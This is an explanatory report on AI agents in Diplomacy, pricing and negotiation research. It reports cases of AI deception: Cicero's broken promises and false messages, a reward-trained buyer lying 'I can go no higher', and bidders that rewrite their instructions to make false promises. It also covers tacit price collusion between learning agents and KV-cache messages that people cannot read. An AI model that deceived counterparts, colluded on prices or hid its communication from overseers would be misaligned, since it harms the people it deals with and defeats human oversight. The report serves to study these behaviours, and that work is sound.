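If France and Italy both benefit from Germany's defeat, two conventions are stable: France attacks with Italy's support, or Italy attacks with France's support. Players do well if they all follow the same convention, but a newcomer who has learned the other one will fail. In press Diplomacy, players could settle who attacks with one short message. Without messages, an agent has to know which convention its partners follow, and it cannot learn that by playing against copies of itself, however long it trains.

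The results between the two DORA runs are good evidence for this explanation. The runs differed only in their random starting point, yet each did badly among six copies of the other. If one had been weaker, the other should have done well against it.

Starting from human play helps an agent learn human conventions. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) had already improved on DipNet with self-play that began from imitation of human play. Bakhtin and colleagues trained another agent that kept drawing its candidate orders from a network trained on human games. This agent scored 36.3% against six copies of SearchBot but only 3.2% against six copies of DORA.

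### Planning that stays close to human play

Even an agent that starts from human play can drift away from it as it learns. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, addressed this with an agent called Diplodocus. Its planning maximises

expected score − λ × D(π‖τ)

where π is the policy under consideration, τ is a policy that imitates people, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far π departs from τ. The number λ sets the penalty for unusual play. Suppose people choose one set of orders 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, but the rarer set would raise the score by 10 percentage points. With λ at 0.1, the best policy chooses the rarer set 23% of the time. With λ at 0.01, it chooses it almost always.

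Diplodocus plans as if the other players had values of λ ranging from 0.0001 to 0.1, but after the opening turn it chooses its own orders with λ at 0.0001. It therefore expects the others to behave in a fairly human way and looks for the best response.

Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Every game had one AI agent and six people, and nobody knew which player was the agent. The two versions scored 27% and 26% and ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA scored 13% and ranked 32nd. Diplodocus clearly played at expert level, but the margins of error were about 4 percentage points, so the results do not prove that it was better than the best people. Three expert players also judged the agents from anonymised games, and each chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

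Meta then used a related planning rule in Cicero, and research on the game turned to agents that can talk. No-press agents can coordinate well with people who share their conventions, but their orders cover only the current turn, so they cannot specify a longer deal, such as both sides leaving a border empty for two years.

### Symbols that acquire a meaning

The rules of Diplomacy give each order a meaning. In the fruit-dividing game described earlier, Cao and colleagues also tested whether agents could give meaning to symbols that had none. Self-interested agents did not give the symbols any meaning. The researchers then rewarded both agents for their combined points.

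| Channel | Share of the best joint score, agents rewarded for the joint total |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| Visible proposals | 93% |
| Symbols | 99% |
| Both | 92% |

These agents had little room to improve, because simple strategies already work well when only the agents' combined reward matters. For example, one agent can take everything it values and leave the rest.

To find out what the symbols conveyed, Cao and colleagues trained software to infer each agent's private values from the messages. It identified the values of the agent that moved second 81% of the time, against 20% by chance, but did little better than chance for the agent that moved first. The second agent revealed its values, and the first compared them with its own and proposed a division. Between self-interested agents, most messages repeated a single symbol, and the software could infer almost nothing from them.

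The rules of the game explain much of this difference. When only the symbols are visible, each agent makes a proposal that the other cannot see before accepting. A self-interested agent could signal that it was leaving the cherries and then keep them, so its partner had no reason to learn what the signal meant. The agents ended up demanding everything, and which of them got it depended on chance. Visible proposals worked better because an agent could see what it was accepting. Agents that shared a reward had no reason to mislead each other, so they could rely on the symbols.

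In Crawford and Sobel's model, vague messages can still help when the conflict of interest is small, although Cao and colleagues cite it for the claim that no communication should be expected once interests diverge. Two agents that value different fruit would both benefit from revealing some of their preferences. The agents also had no memory of earlier games, so they could not punish a misleading signal, and the researchers suspect that repeated play would make the symbols more useful.

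In one experiment, a single agent learned to communicate successfully with five partners that shared its reward, but no common language emerged because the partners used the symbols in very different ways.

### High prices without a message

Sellers can keep prices high without discussing them, which economists call tacit collusion. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning agents would do this. Two agents sold competing products. In each period, both agents chose a price at the same time from a list of 15, which ran from just below the competitive price (about 1.47) to just above the price a monopolist would set (about 1.92). Each agent could see only the two prices from the previous period.

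The agents used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates of how much each price will earn in each situation. Here there are 225 possible pairs of previous prices and 15 new prices to choose from, so the table has 3,375 entries. After each period, the agent updates the entry for the price it has just charged:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

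In the main experiment, α, the weight on new information, was 0.15, and δ, the weight on future profit, was 0.95. The agents chose prices at random at first, then relied more and more on their tables. The δ term lets an agent learn that a price cut can reduce later profit. A cut may bring more profit now, but if the rival responds with low prices, the best estimate in the new situation is low, which lowers the estimate for the cut.

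The agents' profits ended up 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. With other learning settings, the figure ranged from 70% to 90%. It was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. It fell to 16% when Calvano and colleagues reduced δ to 0.35, and agents without memory also made only modest extra profits. High prices in this experiment therefore depended on the agents remembering the past and valuing the future.

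The researchers then forced one agent to cut its price for a single period. If both had been charging 1.78, the rival typically lowered its price to about 1.54 in the next period. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the agent that cut its price first ended up worse off overall. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned to punish price cuts and then resume cooperation.

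### Punishment or habit

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and found the same high prices and the same response to a price cut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do not think the response is a punishment. When they forced one agent to raise its price, the rival cut its price in 960 of the pairs, much as it did after a price cut. In 89% of pairs, prices returned to the same pattern from every possible starting point, whatever had disturbed them.

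Calvano and colleagues had seen nearly the same thing in 92% of their pairs, and took it as a sign that the agents could restart cooperation after any disruption. In their experiments, both prices first fell further after a small cut, which they argued would not happen if the system were merely drifting back to its resting point. The response to price rises does not settle the dispute either, because agents following a strict rule could punish any departure from the usual price.

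A stronger objection is that cheating would have been profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible plan against each agent's fixed policy and found that it would increase profit by 17.5% on average. In five pairs trained until their behaviour was stable, as in the original study, the gain was 10.4%. The original study had reported that about half the pairs were playing best responses to each other, but they say it checked only single changes along the usual path of prices. If they are right, most of these pairs did not have a self-enforcing agreement, and prices stayed high because neither agent had discovered the more profitable plan.

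The agents' cooperation also depended on their partners. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired agents from separate training runs and stopped further learning, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. In a similar test by Calvano and colleagues, the profit measure fell from 85% to about 20%, although it partly recovered as the agents kept learning. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), collusion also vanished outside the training environment, but further learning did not restore it. Collusion persisted, however, when the researchers restricted the strategies the agents could learn, which kept them from adapting too closely to one rival.

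It is unclear how much of this applies to real markets. The original agents took about 850,000 periods to settle in a typical setting, which would be almost a century if prices changed every hour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms can learn to collude much faster, but only in some runs. It also discusses evidence from German petrol stations, where collusion seems to have taken a couple of years to develop. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso gave agents 200 prices to choose from instead of 15, with the same amount of training, collusion weakened and prices were only 23% of the way to the monopoly level. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, finds little evidence that Q-learning is common in real pricing software.

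High prices alone are not evidence of an agreement, even a tacit one. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning sellers can get stuck at high prices once they stop experimenting, and gives a minimum probability that this will happen. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) discusses sellers that ignore their rivals' prices, and so cannot punish a price cut, but can still end up charging above the competitive level.

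The sellers could also only make deals by choosing prices. When Calvano and colleagues gave one seller lower costs, the two could have earned the most in total if that seller had sold more and the other less. The other seller would have needed a payment to make this worthwhile, but the agents had no way to offer one. Partly for this reason, the profit measure fell from 85% to 71% when one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's. Sellers that can chat, covered in a later section, can at least propose such a payment.

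## Experiments that train agents to negotiate in language

Agents that learn to negotiate by imitating people pick up people's wording and their readiness to settle. Rewarding the agents for the deals they get changes both. They can learn when to hold out, but they can also learn to say whatever works on their training partner, whether or not it is true.

### Imitation, reward and planning

Lewis and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory tested four versions of their 2017 negotiator for the game of books, hats and balls. The simplest only imitated human conversations. Another began by imitating them, then practised for points against a fixed copy of the imitator.

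The other two versions also planned before speaking. At each turn, the software drafted 10 possible messages, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the message with the best average result. It could simulate the conversation because the network had learned to predict both players' words. Planning helps because there are few ways to accept an offer and many ways to make a new one, so "deal" is often the most likely single reply even when a counter-offer would earn more.

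Each pair of scores in the table shows the software's average and then its partner's, out of 10. A negotiation that ended without a deal counts as 0.

| Version | Against the imitator | Against people | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4, 5.5 | 4.7, 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Imitation and reward | 7.1, 4.2 | 4.3, 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Imitation and planning | 7.3, 5.1 | 5.2, 5.4 | 72.1% |
| All three | 8.3, 4.2 | 4.6, 4.2 | 57.2% |

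The version with all three beat the imitator by a wide margin and also outscored its human partners. But its average score against people was no better than the imitator's, because 43% of its games with them ended without a deal. It tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. The imitator eventually gave in, but people often preferred getting nothing to agreeing.

### Feigned interest

Some of the software's tactics looked like bluffing, such as its demand for worthless books in the game described earlier. Lewis and colleagues found numerous cases like this and wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to. The human players were generally honest, so an agent that only imitates them is unlikely to send a deceptive message, but an agent that plans will send one anyway if its simulated conversations end well.

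"Deceive" may be too strong a word. A demand for worthless books makes no claim about their value, so it is not a lie as this report defines it. The researchers gave no rate for the behaviour and did not test whether the software kept track of what its partner believed. The software may have opened with large demands simply because they scored well in practice.

### The drift away from English

When both agents in a practice game kept learning, their messages drifted away from human language, because the reward depended only on the deal and the agents could settle on any wording that both responded to. To limit this, Lewis and colleagues kept one agent fixed and made one update based on human conversations after every four based on reward. The agents trained with reward still predicted human messages slightly less well than the one trained only to imitate them, but all of them could hold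 a conversation with people.

News stories in the summer of 2017 claimed that Facebook had shut the project down in alarm because its agents had invented their own language. The paper, which came out that June, treats the agents' drift from English as a routine training problem and mentions it to explain why the researchers updated only one of the two agents during reinforcement learning. They changed the training method, finished their experiments and released the code and data.

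### Separating strategy from wording

In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) tried to prevent such drift by not using reward to train the agents' wording. They collected 6,682 conversations in which people haggled over items from real Craigslist advertisements. In one, a seller asked $275 for a used television, the buyer offered $150, and they settled on $225 with free delivery.

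Their software has three parts. A parser reduces each incoming message to a short code, such as "propose, price 150". A manager chooses the code for the reply from fewer than ten types of move. A generator then finds a human-written sentence that suits the code and the conversation, and fills in the price. Reward training changes only the manager. Cicero, the Diplomacy agent covered in the next section, also combines a language model with a separate planner.

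For comparison, He and colleagues applied reward directly to software that chose its own words. When it was rewarded for a good price on the Craigslist task, three sentences made up 82% of what it wrote. It almost always opened with "i can pick it up" and then offered its target price. The same thing happened in the game of books and hats, but there they had left out the updates on human conversations, so that result shows how reward affects wording without that safeguard.

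Separating strategy from wording made the wording more natural. People rated the price-seeking agent's behaviour at 2.8 out of 5 for human-likeness, against 1.7 for the version that chose words and 4.3 for other people. But its strategy was no better. It had learned to insist on one offer, again by practising against an imitator that usually gave in after a few turns. Only 22% of its negotiations with people ended in a deal, compared with 91% between two people. Adding a hand-written rule to split the difference between the two latest offers raised its deal rate to 75%, and the agent still got better prices than the midpoint between the two sides' targets.

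### Training a language model on the price

Current experiments start from models that already write fluently. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, from April 2026, trained Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, to act as a buyer. The seller was a copy of the same model without this training. Software blocked any sale below the seller's cost, so the buyer could not profit from the seller's mistakes. The two bargained for up to six rounds over products from Amazon price records, with 802 products for training and 128 for testing. On each turn, an agent wrote private reasoning, a message and a formal action, and the other saw only the message and the action.

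When the two agreed on a price, the buyer received

reward = (budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

Suppose the buyer has $56 for a bottle of cologne that cost the seller $23.24. The buyer earns a reward of 0.79 for paying $30, and 0 for paying $56 or ending without a deal. It loses 1 point for offering more than its budget or breaking the required format. If the seller's cost is above the buyer's budget, any sale gives a negative reward, so the buyer does best to walk away. In each training step, the buyer negotiated eight times over each of 64 products, and training favoured the attempts that did better than the average for the same product.

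The untrained buyer usually opened close to its budget. Over the first 12 steps, it learned to open much lower. Sellers began to refuse, and the deal rate reached its lowest point between steps 12 and 20. The buyer then raised its opening offers somewhat, and the deal rate recovered. From about step 30 to step 60, it lowered its offers again, but about 90% of the possible deals still went through. The researchers attribute the improvement in this last stage to persuasion, but they did not test the trained buyer without its messages, so better-chosen offers could explain some or all of it.

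The next table compares buyers against the kind of seller used in training and against a GPT-5.4 seller, which the trained buyer had never negotiated with. The deal rates cover only cases in which both sides could gain.

| Buyer | Reward, usual seller | Deals | Reward, GPT-5.4 seller | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.77 | 92.0% | 0.41 | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.01 | 73.4% | −0.27 | 60.5% |
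| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.40 | 91.8% | 0.18 | 91.4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.34 | 91.2% | 0.11 | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0.32 | 91.8% | 0.12 | 92.6% |

The trained buyer beat much larger models, but it had practised this exact task and they had only their instructions. Its advantage carried over to the new seller, but it missed a quarter of the deals that could have benefited both sides, while GPT-5.4 missed fewer than a tenth. The buyer's reward does not count what the seller loses when such a deal fails.

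The trained buyer also outperformed GPT-5.4 against difficult sellers. When the researchers told the seller to refuse nearly every offer, the trained buyer still closed 40% of negotiations, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Against a seller that begged for a higher price, it earned a reward of 0.70, compared with 0.38 for GPT-5.4. Against an insulting seller, it earned 0.50, while the paper reports GPT-5.4's reward inconsistently, as 0.13 in one place and 0.23 in another.

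### "I can go no higher"

In the paper's sample conversations about the cologne, the untrained buyer offered $50, then truthfully said that $56 was its maximum and paid it. The trained buyer opened at $10 and moved to $25. It then noted in its private reasoning that even $35 was "still under my budget of $56", but wrote to the seller, "$30? I can go no higher", and the seller accepted.

The buyer lied about its reservation price, and its reasoning shows that it had the true figure in view. Training did not directly reward lying, but it rewarded low prices and did not penalize false statements. The untrained seller had also bluffed, claiming it could not go below $30 when its cost was $23.24, so reward training is not the only source of such statements. The researchers call the buyer's statement persuasive framing and do not report how often it made false claims. One pair of conversations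 is not enough to show whether training made the buyer less honest overall.

### What the reward and the partner teach

A different reward can produce almost the opposite behavior. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, also from April 2026, smaller Qwen3 models were first trained to imitate sample negotiations. This roughly doubled their share of the gains, but they reached fewer deals. Training with a reward against a fixed opponent then restored the deals but reduced their share. The paper attributes this to a reward that did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad price.

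Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained four sizes of Google's open Gemma 4 model to sell under contracts with seven to ten terms. Having several terms leaves room for trades that help both sides, such as a lower price in return for a service plan. The score runs from 0 for the seller's worst contract to 1 for its best, with −0.3 for no deal. Against buyers played by Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, the best 12-billion-parameter seller scored 0.60. Those two larger models scored 0.52 and 0.50 as sellers. The untrained Gemma model had already scored 0.53, about level with the larger models, so training mainly explains its lead over them.

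Much of the improvement came at the buyer's expense. At the standard learning rate (the size of each training adjustment), about 90% of the two largest sellers' gains came out of the buyer's share. Tripling the rate reduced this to about half and raised the two sides' combined score. The reward did not include the buyer's interests in either case.

Tabacof and Joglekar also trained their smallest seller at ten times the standard rate. Its score rose by 0.11 against GPT-5.6-Terra but did not rise against Claude Sonnet 5. All its training partners had been GPT models, so it had probably learned to exploit their habits. The 2017 and 2018 agents had the same problem with people, but here both the familiar and the unfamiliar partner were language models.

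### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

An agent can also adapt while the underlying model stays the same. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) made pairs of agents compete for contracts. The bidders were GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Grok-4, Kimi-K2, Qwen3-Max-Preview and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Each bidder knew its own true costs, skills and schedule. An older model, GPT-4o, played the client and saw only what the bidders told it. After five rounds, a bidder reviewed the results and rewrote its own instructions once.

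The 50 scenarios put honest agents at a disadvantage. In one, a client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days, and the other cannot work for less than $6,500, so neither can truthfully promise what the client wants.

GPT-4o also checked every statement against the bidder's private profile. In a sample of 50 sessions, two human experts largely agreed with it about which turns contained falsehoods (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 means perfect agreement). The bidders had the true figures in their instructions, so these falsehoods are better evidence of lying than a broken promise would be. The study measured the share of sessions with at least one falsehood, the number of false claims per session and the share of turns that contained a falsehood.

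Before any agent had revised its strategy, 84–94% of sessions already contained a falsehood, under instructions that neither allowed nor forbade deception. Revision made falsehoods more frequent in all six models. GPT-5's share of deceptive turns rose from 64% to 78%, and its win rate rose from 6% to 48%.

It is hard to say how much of that success came from lying. The client was told to pick one of the two bidders, but their win rates before the revision add up to 12% at most, so the starting point is unclear. The client also gave the bidders feedback, which could have helped them improve their proposals without lying.

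### Whether honest strategies survived

Ying and colleagues ran another test with three of the models and ten scenarios, and advised some agents to win without lying. These agents could win, and Gemini won every contract, but they still deceived the client in about 40% of turns. Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after a revision without such advice. The researchers interpret the higher number as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, but by their own definition it counts false claims. The agents' basic instructions also still permitted misrepresentation. The experiment therefore compared more and less frequent deception and had no honest group.

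Strategies the researchers had steered towards deception transferred better to new contracts. With these strategies, Gemini and Qwen won in all nine new scenarios, while Qwen won only 67% of the time with a strategy developed under advice to be honest. A deceptive bidder can easily reuse the approach of promising whatever the client wants, but an honest bidder has to find a real advantage each time.

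The client made this worse because its instructions told it to consider whether a bidder had explicitly promised to meet the requirements, and it had no way to check those promises. Nobody delivered the work, so no bidder was penalized for missing a deadline. In the theory of cheap talk, a client that understood the bidders' incentives would give little weight to promises that every bidder wants it to believe. The results show that deception can benefit the speaker when the listener trusts unverifiable claims and never learns the outcome, but not that honest bidders lose in markets where clients can inspect the work or remember who let them down.

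### Can people still read the messages?

Training with reward can still damage an agent's English. When Tabacof and Joglekar trained their smallest seller at ten times the standard rate, 53% of its turns began with "I appreciate" and 92% of all its turns contained fragments of code. It also sometimes sent unfilled templates, such as a request to mention its specialty. These faults appeared even though training penalised the model for moving away from its original behaviour. At three times the standard rate, the same model showed none of them unusually often.

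The Qwen3 buyer trained on Amazon products had no such penalty, yet its sample conversation is still in ordinary English. This may be because the seller was a fixed model that understood English, much like the fixed imitator that Lewis and colleagues used in 2017, so a private code would not have helped the buyer. When two language models are trained together, neither stays fixed, so this constraint is gone.

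### Messages without words

Other researchers are deliberately removing the text. A language model turns each word or piece of a word into vectors (lists of numbers), which it processes in many layers. At each layer, it saves two vectors for each piece, a key and a value, in a store called the KV cache, which it uses to produce later words. When one model sends text to another, most of this information is lost, and the receiving model has to compute its own vectors from the text.

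In *Agent Primitives* (2026), one agent instead passes its cache to another. The receiver joins it to the cache of its own instructions and renumbers the positions so that the two form one sequence. It can then continue almost as if it had processed the sender's material itself. The survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) counts 18 main methods for sending internal information between agents. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes two that send something other than a cache. CIPHER sends weighted averages of word vectors, and Interlat sends vectors from the model's last layer.

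Skipping the text saves time because the sender does not have to generate a message one token at a time. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) report that their method was 8.5 times faster than text in early experiments. It uses a small trained translator, so the two models can differ, whereas simpler methods require both agents to share an architecture. For agents that do share one, *KVMARK* (2026) reports consistent gains in accuracy over text on tests of mathematics, common sense and programming.

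The drawback is that people can no longer read the messages. When the agents' language drifted by accident in 2017, they were still choosing from a list of words, so anyone looking at a conversation could see that something had gone wrong. A cache contains no sentences, so people need another tool to interpret it, much as Cao and colleagues had to train software to discover what their agents' symbols revealed.

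In nearly all of this research, agents work together rather than bargain. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) notes that the papers it reviews mainly deal with cooperation, efficiency and communication between different models. Its own experiments add malicious members to a team that has to combine evidence, which is closer to sabotage than to negotiation.

Negotiators would have reason to avoid sharing their caches. An agent's cache reflects everything it has read, which may include its reservation price, so sharing the whole cache could reveal the price it needs to hide. If agents did bargain this way, outsiders would find it harder to catch broken promises, because they would need a reliable translation of each message before they could compare it with what the agent did.

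## Cicero in the game of Diplomacy, and later audits of its honesty

Meta's Cicero combined the two kinds of agent described so far. A planner much like those of the no-press agents chose orders from Diplomacy's action space, and a language model wrote English messages based on the plan. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reported that Cicero scored twice as much as its human opponents while being "largely honest and helpful" to them. Other researchers have disputed the second claim.

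Cicero dates from 2022, and its language model has 2.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Later agents are built differently. But Cicero made an explicit plan before writing each message, so researchers can compare what it planned, what it wrote and what it did.

### Learning from people who talk

Cicero learned from 125,261 games people played on the website webDiplomacy. Players exchanged 12.9 million messages in 40,408 of these games. One of its networks learned to predict every player's orders from the board, the recent moves and the conversations one player could see.

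An agent that chooses its moves only by imitating people is easy to manipulate with false messages. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes a position in which a network trained to imitate human players gave a 94% probability that England would ship an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to ship the army to Belgium, although England had not agreed to this, and the network gave Belgium a probability of 85%. In human games, people write such messages after reaching an agreement, so the network predicted the move that Russia's message described.

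### From conversation to plan

Cicero's planner therefore weighs the imitation network's predictions against each player's interests. It uses a rule called piKL, which also guided the no-press agent Diplodocus. The planner assumes that each player i maximises

U_i(π_i, π_−i) = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ × D_KL(π_i‖τ_i)

Here π_i is player i's policy, π_−i denotes the other players' policies, and u_i is player i's expected score under these policies. The anchor policy, τ_i, is the imitation network's prediction of what a person would do in the same position. As in Diplodocus, D_KL measures how far π_i departs from τ_i (the average of ln(π_i/τ_i) over the orders that π_i selects), and λ sets the penalty for departing.

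In Cicero, τ depends on the conversation as well as the board and past moves, which were its only inputs in Diplodocus. This is how other players' messages can change Cicero's plan.

If the other players' policies stay fixed, the best policy gives each set of orders a probability proportional to τ × exp(u/λ). Suppose Cicero is France and has proposed a truce to England, whose fleet can either withdraw or attack. Attacking would raise England's expected score by 0.05, on a scale where the whole game is worth 1. After a friendly reply, the imitation network puts the chance of an attack at 20%. After a hostile one, it says 90%. The planner's forecast of an attack then depends on λ:

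| England's reply | Imitation alone | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.03 | λ = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 20% | 23% | 57% | Almost 100% |
| Hostile | 90% | 91% | 98% | Almost 100% |

With a friendly reply and λ at 0.03, withdrawing has a weight of 0.8 and attacking a weight of 0.2 × exp(0.05/0.03), or about 1.06. The chance of an attack is therefore 1.06/1.86, or 57%. England's words strongly affect the prediction when λ is high but hardly affect it when λ is very low, because the planner then predicts that England will do whatever benefits it most.

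Like Diplodocus, Cicero allows for a range of λ. It uses six values between 0.001 and 0.3, with some adjustments for the position. It has no separate test for whether a message is a lie and relies on this calculation to discount promises that a player would gain by breaking.

In a real game the other policies do not stay fixed, since each player's best orders depend on what the others do. The planner handles this by repeating the calculation 256 times and averaging the results. It also makes a separate forecast for each opponent, because the conversations are private. If Cicero and Austria agree on a surprise attack against Italy, the forecast of Italy's orders must not depend on Italy knowing about it.

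Finally, Cicero chooses its own set of orders to maximise expected score + 0.003 × ln τ, where τ is the probability that a person who had had the same conversations would give those orders. The second term only slightly favours orders that fit what Cicero has said.

The estimates of expected score come from self-play, in which a penalty kept the agents close to human play. The agents exchanged no messages during this training because generating them would have taken too much computation. The network that estimates scores therefore takes only the board and recent moves as input, not the conversation.

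### From plan to message

Before writing to another player, Cicero also chooses orders to seek from that player. It picks the orders that are best for Cicero among those that both the planner and a model of human conversation rate as reasonably likely. The designers use "intent" to mean the two players' orders plus a rough continuation into later turns.

For example, suppose Cicero is playing Austria and plans to move from Vienna to Bohemia with support from Italy's army in Tyrolia. The language model receives this intent along with the board and the earlier messages. It then generates a message to Italy proposing that they work together and requesting support for the move.

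To teach the language model to follow intents, the designers had to label millions of human messages with the orders each message referred to. The orders that players eventually gave were unreliable labels, because some players had lied and others had changed their plans. The designers instead trained a labelling network on conversations and orders, leaving out the 5% of turns that looked most like lies. When the network labelled a message, they added an invented reply to the conversation, "I've entered those orders", so that it would label the message as if the two players had agreed. On a small test set, the labels matched the content of the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

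A human player's false promise to move to Sweden would therefore usually be labelled "move to Sweden", whatever the player did next. This taught the language model to state the plan it was given, even though it had learned from people who sometimes lied.

Two expert players, both co-authors on the paper, rated unfiltered messages written for 126 game situations. They judged 93% of Cicero's messages consistent with its plan, compared with 83% for a version given the board but not the plan, and 76% for one given only the conversation.

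### Filtering the messages

Cicero often drafted several messages before it sent one. A set of 16 classifiers checked these drafts for nonsense, such as references to moves that had never happened, and rejected 53% of them in the league games.

Another filter rejected draft messages that would make Cicero's planned orders seem clearly less likely to a reader. In tests, it caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan. Some contradictions still got through. Meta AI (2022) included an example in its announcement, in which Cicero asked Italy to move to Venice and later objected to the move.

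A third filter checked whether a message would hurt Cicero's plans. Cicero might intend to attack the player it was writing to, and an honest message could reveal the attack. For each of eight drafts, the planner estimated how the recipient would respond and how well Cicero's intended orders would then do. If the estimated results differed enough, it discarded the three worst drafts. Cicero could therefore avoid mentioning an attack without stating anything false about it.

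During the negotiation period, Cicero made a new plan every time it sent or received a message. When time ran out, it played its most recent plan.

### The online league

Cicero played 40 games against 82 different people in an online league between August and October 2022. Each negotiation period lasted five minutes, and Cicero sent 5,277 messages in all. Its average score was 25.8%, while its opponents averaged 12.4%.

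Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second of the 19 who had played at least five. It came 10th among all 83 participants, but most of those above it had played only one or a few games. It also won a 21-participant tournament that was part of the league.

The website warned users in general terms that it took part in AI research, but nobody told the players that they were facing an AI in these games. Brown and colleagues explain that people might otherwise have tried to identify the agent and treated it differently. One player suspected that an account was a bot, but the suspicion did not spread. The researchers told all the players afterwards. The experiment therefore depended on opponents mistaking Cicero for a human, whatever it said about its plans.

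### How an honest message becomes a broken promise

The designers mainly claimed that Cicero's messages were honest when it wrote them. Mike Lewis, who had also led the 2017 work on the books-and-hats negotiator, said that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab" and that its messages matched its current plans, but that it sometimes changed its mind. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes this statement and points out that Cicero could change its plan seconds after announcing it and keep talking without mentioning the change.

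Several parts of the design make this likely. The component that decided whether to message a player had no access to the current plan, so dropping a promise did not in itself prompt a correction. If Cicero drafted a warning that it now planned to attack, the strategic filter's criteria favored rejecting it.

The planner also gave little weight to keeping promises. Suppose that, after a conversation, the imitation network assigns the promised orders 100 times the probability of a betrayal. The term that favours consistency is then worth 0.003 × ln 100, or about 0.014, so Cicero would betray its partner if that raised its expected score by more than 1.4 percentage points. The score estimates could not include a penalty for the broken promise itself, because the network that produced them did not receive the promise as input. They could reflect only the attack and the resulting position on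 the board.

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not model how its messages would affect its relationships over the rest of the game. Adam Lerer, another designer, said the team abandoned deliberate deception partly because Cicero could not work out how much a lie would hurt it later. The same weakness affects honest promises, since an agent that cannot estimate the harm from losing trust will also underestimate the value of keeping its word.

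Cicero's promises about later turns were even less tied to its planning. The planner chose orders only for the current turn, and a network that imitated people supplied the intended moves for later turns. A promise to leave a border empty for two years was therefore not based on anything the planner had worked out.

### The charge of deception

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined transcripts of Cicero's games and called it "an expert liar". They define deception as the systematic production of false beliefs in others in pursuit of some goal other than the truth. This definition does not require a system to have beliefs or intentions of its own. They give four main examples:

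- As France, Cicero agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then told England that it would help defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and reported back to Germany that they were ready to attack.
- Also as France, it agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone, then soon proposed to Germany that they attack England.
- As Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to attack first.
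- After a technical failure had kept it offline for ten minutes, it told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

When the journal *Patterns* published the paper in 2024, Courthouse News quoted Park as saying the team had found many examples of Cicero "systematically deceiving the human players".

The designers had already answered this kind of criticism in December 2022, when they took questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official. They said Cicero might not follow through on what it had discussed, but did not lie to mislead opponents. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy champion on the team, said it had only ever "lied" by accident, because it meant its messages when it sent them and then changed its plan. In another answer, MetaAI_Official wrote that Cicero always tries to maximise its own score, with a penalty for playing unlike a human.

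A change of plan could explain why Cicero broke its agreements with England and Russia. By this report's definitions, these are broken promises, and the transcripts do not show that they were lies. Cicero's explanation to Russia is weak evidence of whether it lied. Cicero's intents contained orders but no reasons, so the language model wrote the explanation without access to the planner's calculations.

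The North Sea exchange is harder to defend. As Park and colleagues point out, Cicero had agreed on the attack with Germany before it reassured England, so it did not make the promise first and change its mind later. There are still possible explanations other than a scheme to trick England. Intents could not express conditions, so a promise to defend England *if* somebody invaded did not correspond to anything in the plan. Also, in these fast games, a separate machine handled each conversation and could be slightly behind on the others. One would need to see the intended orders behind each message to tell a scheme from a malfunction. Either way, the message to England did not match the plan Cicero had just discussed with Germany.

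The girlfriend message was plainly false, but it had nothing to do with the planner. Language models trained on human chat tend to invent personal details, and the designers had blocked about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "internet", to reduce this. Park and colleagues suggest that the message may have helped Cicero by making it seem human, but there is no sign that Cicero chose it for that reason.

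Some readers thought the dispute mattered little. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *On the Diplomacy AI* compared Cicero to a computer opponent in the strategy game *Civilization* that attacks despite a peace treaty. The comparison is about how much the behaviour matters outside the game, and it does not show that Cicero kept its word.

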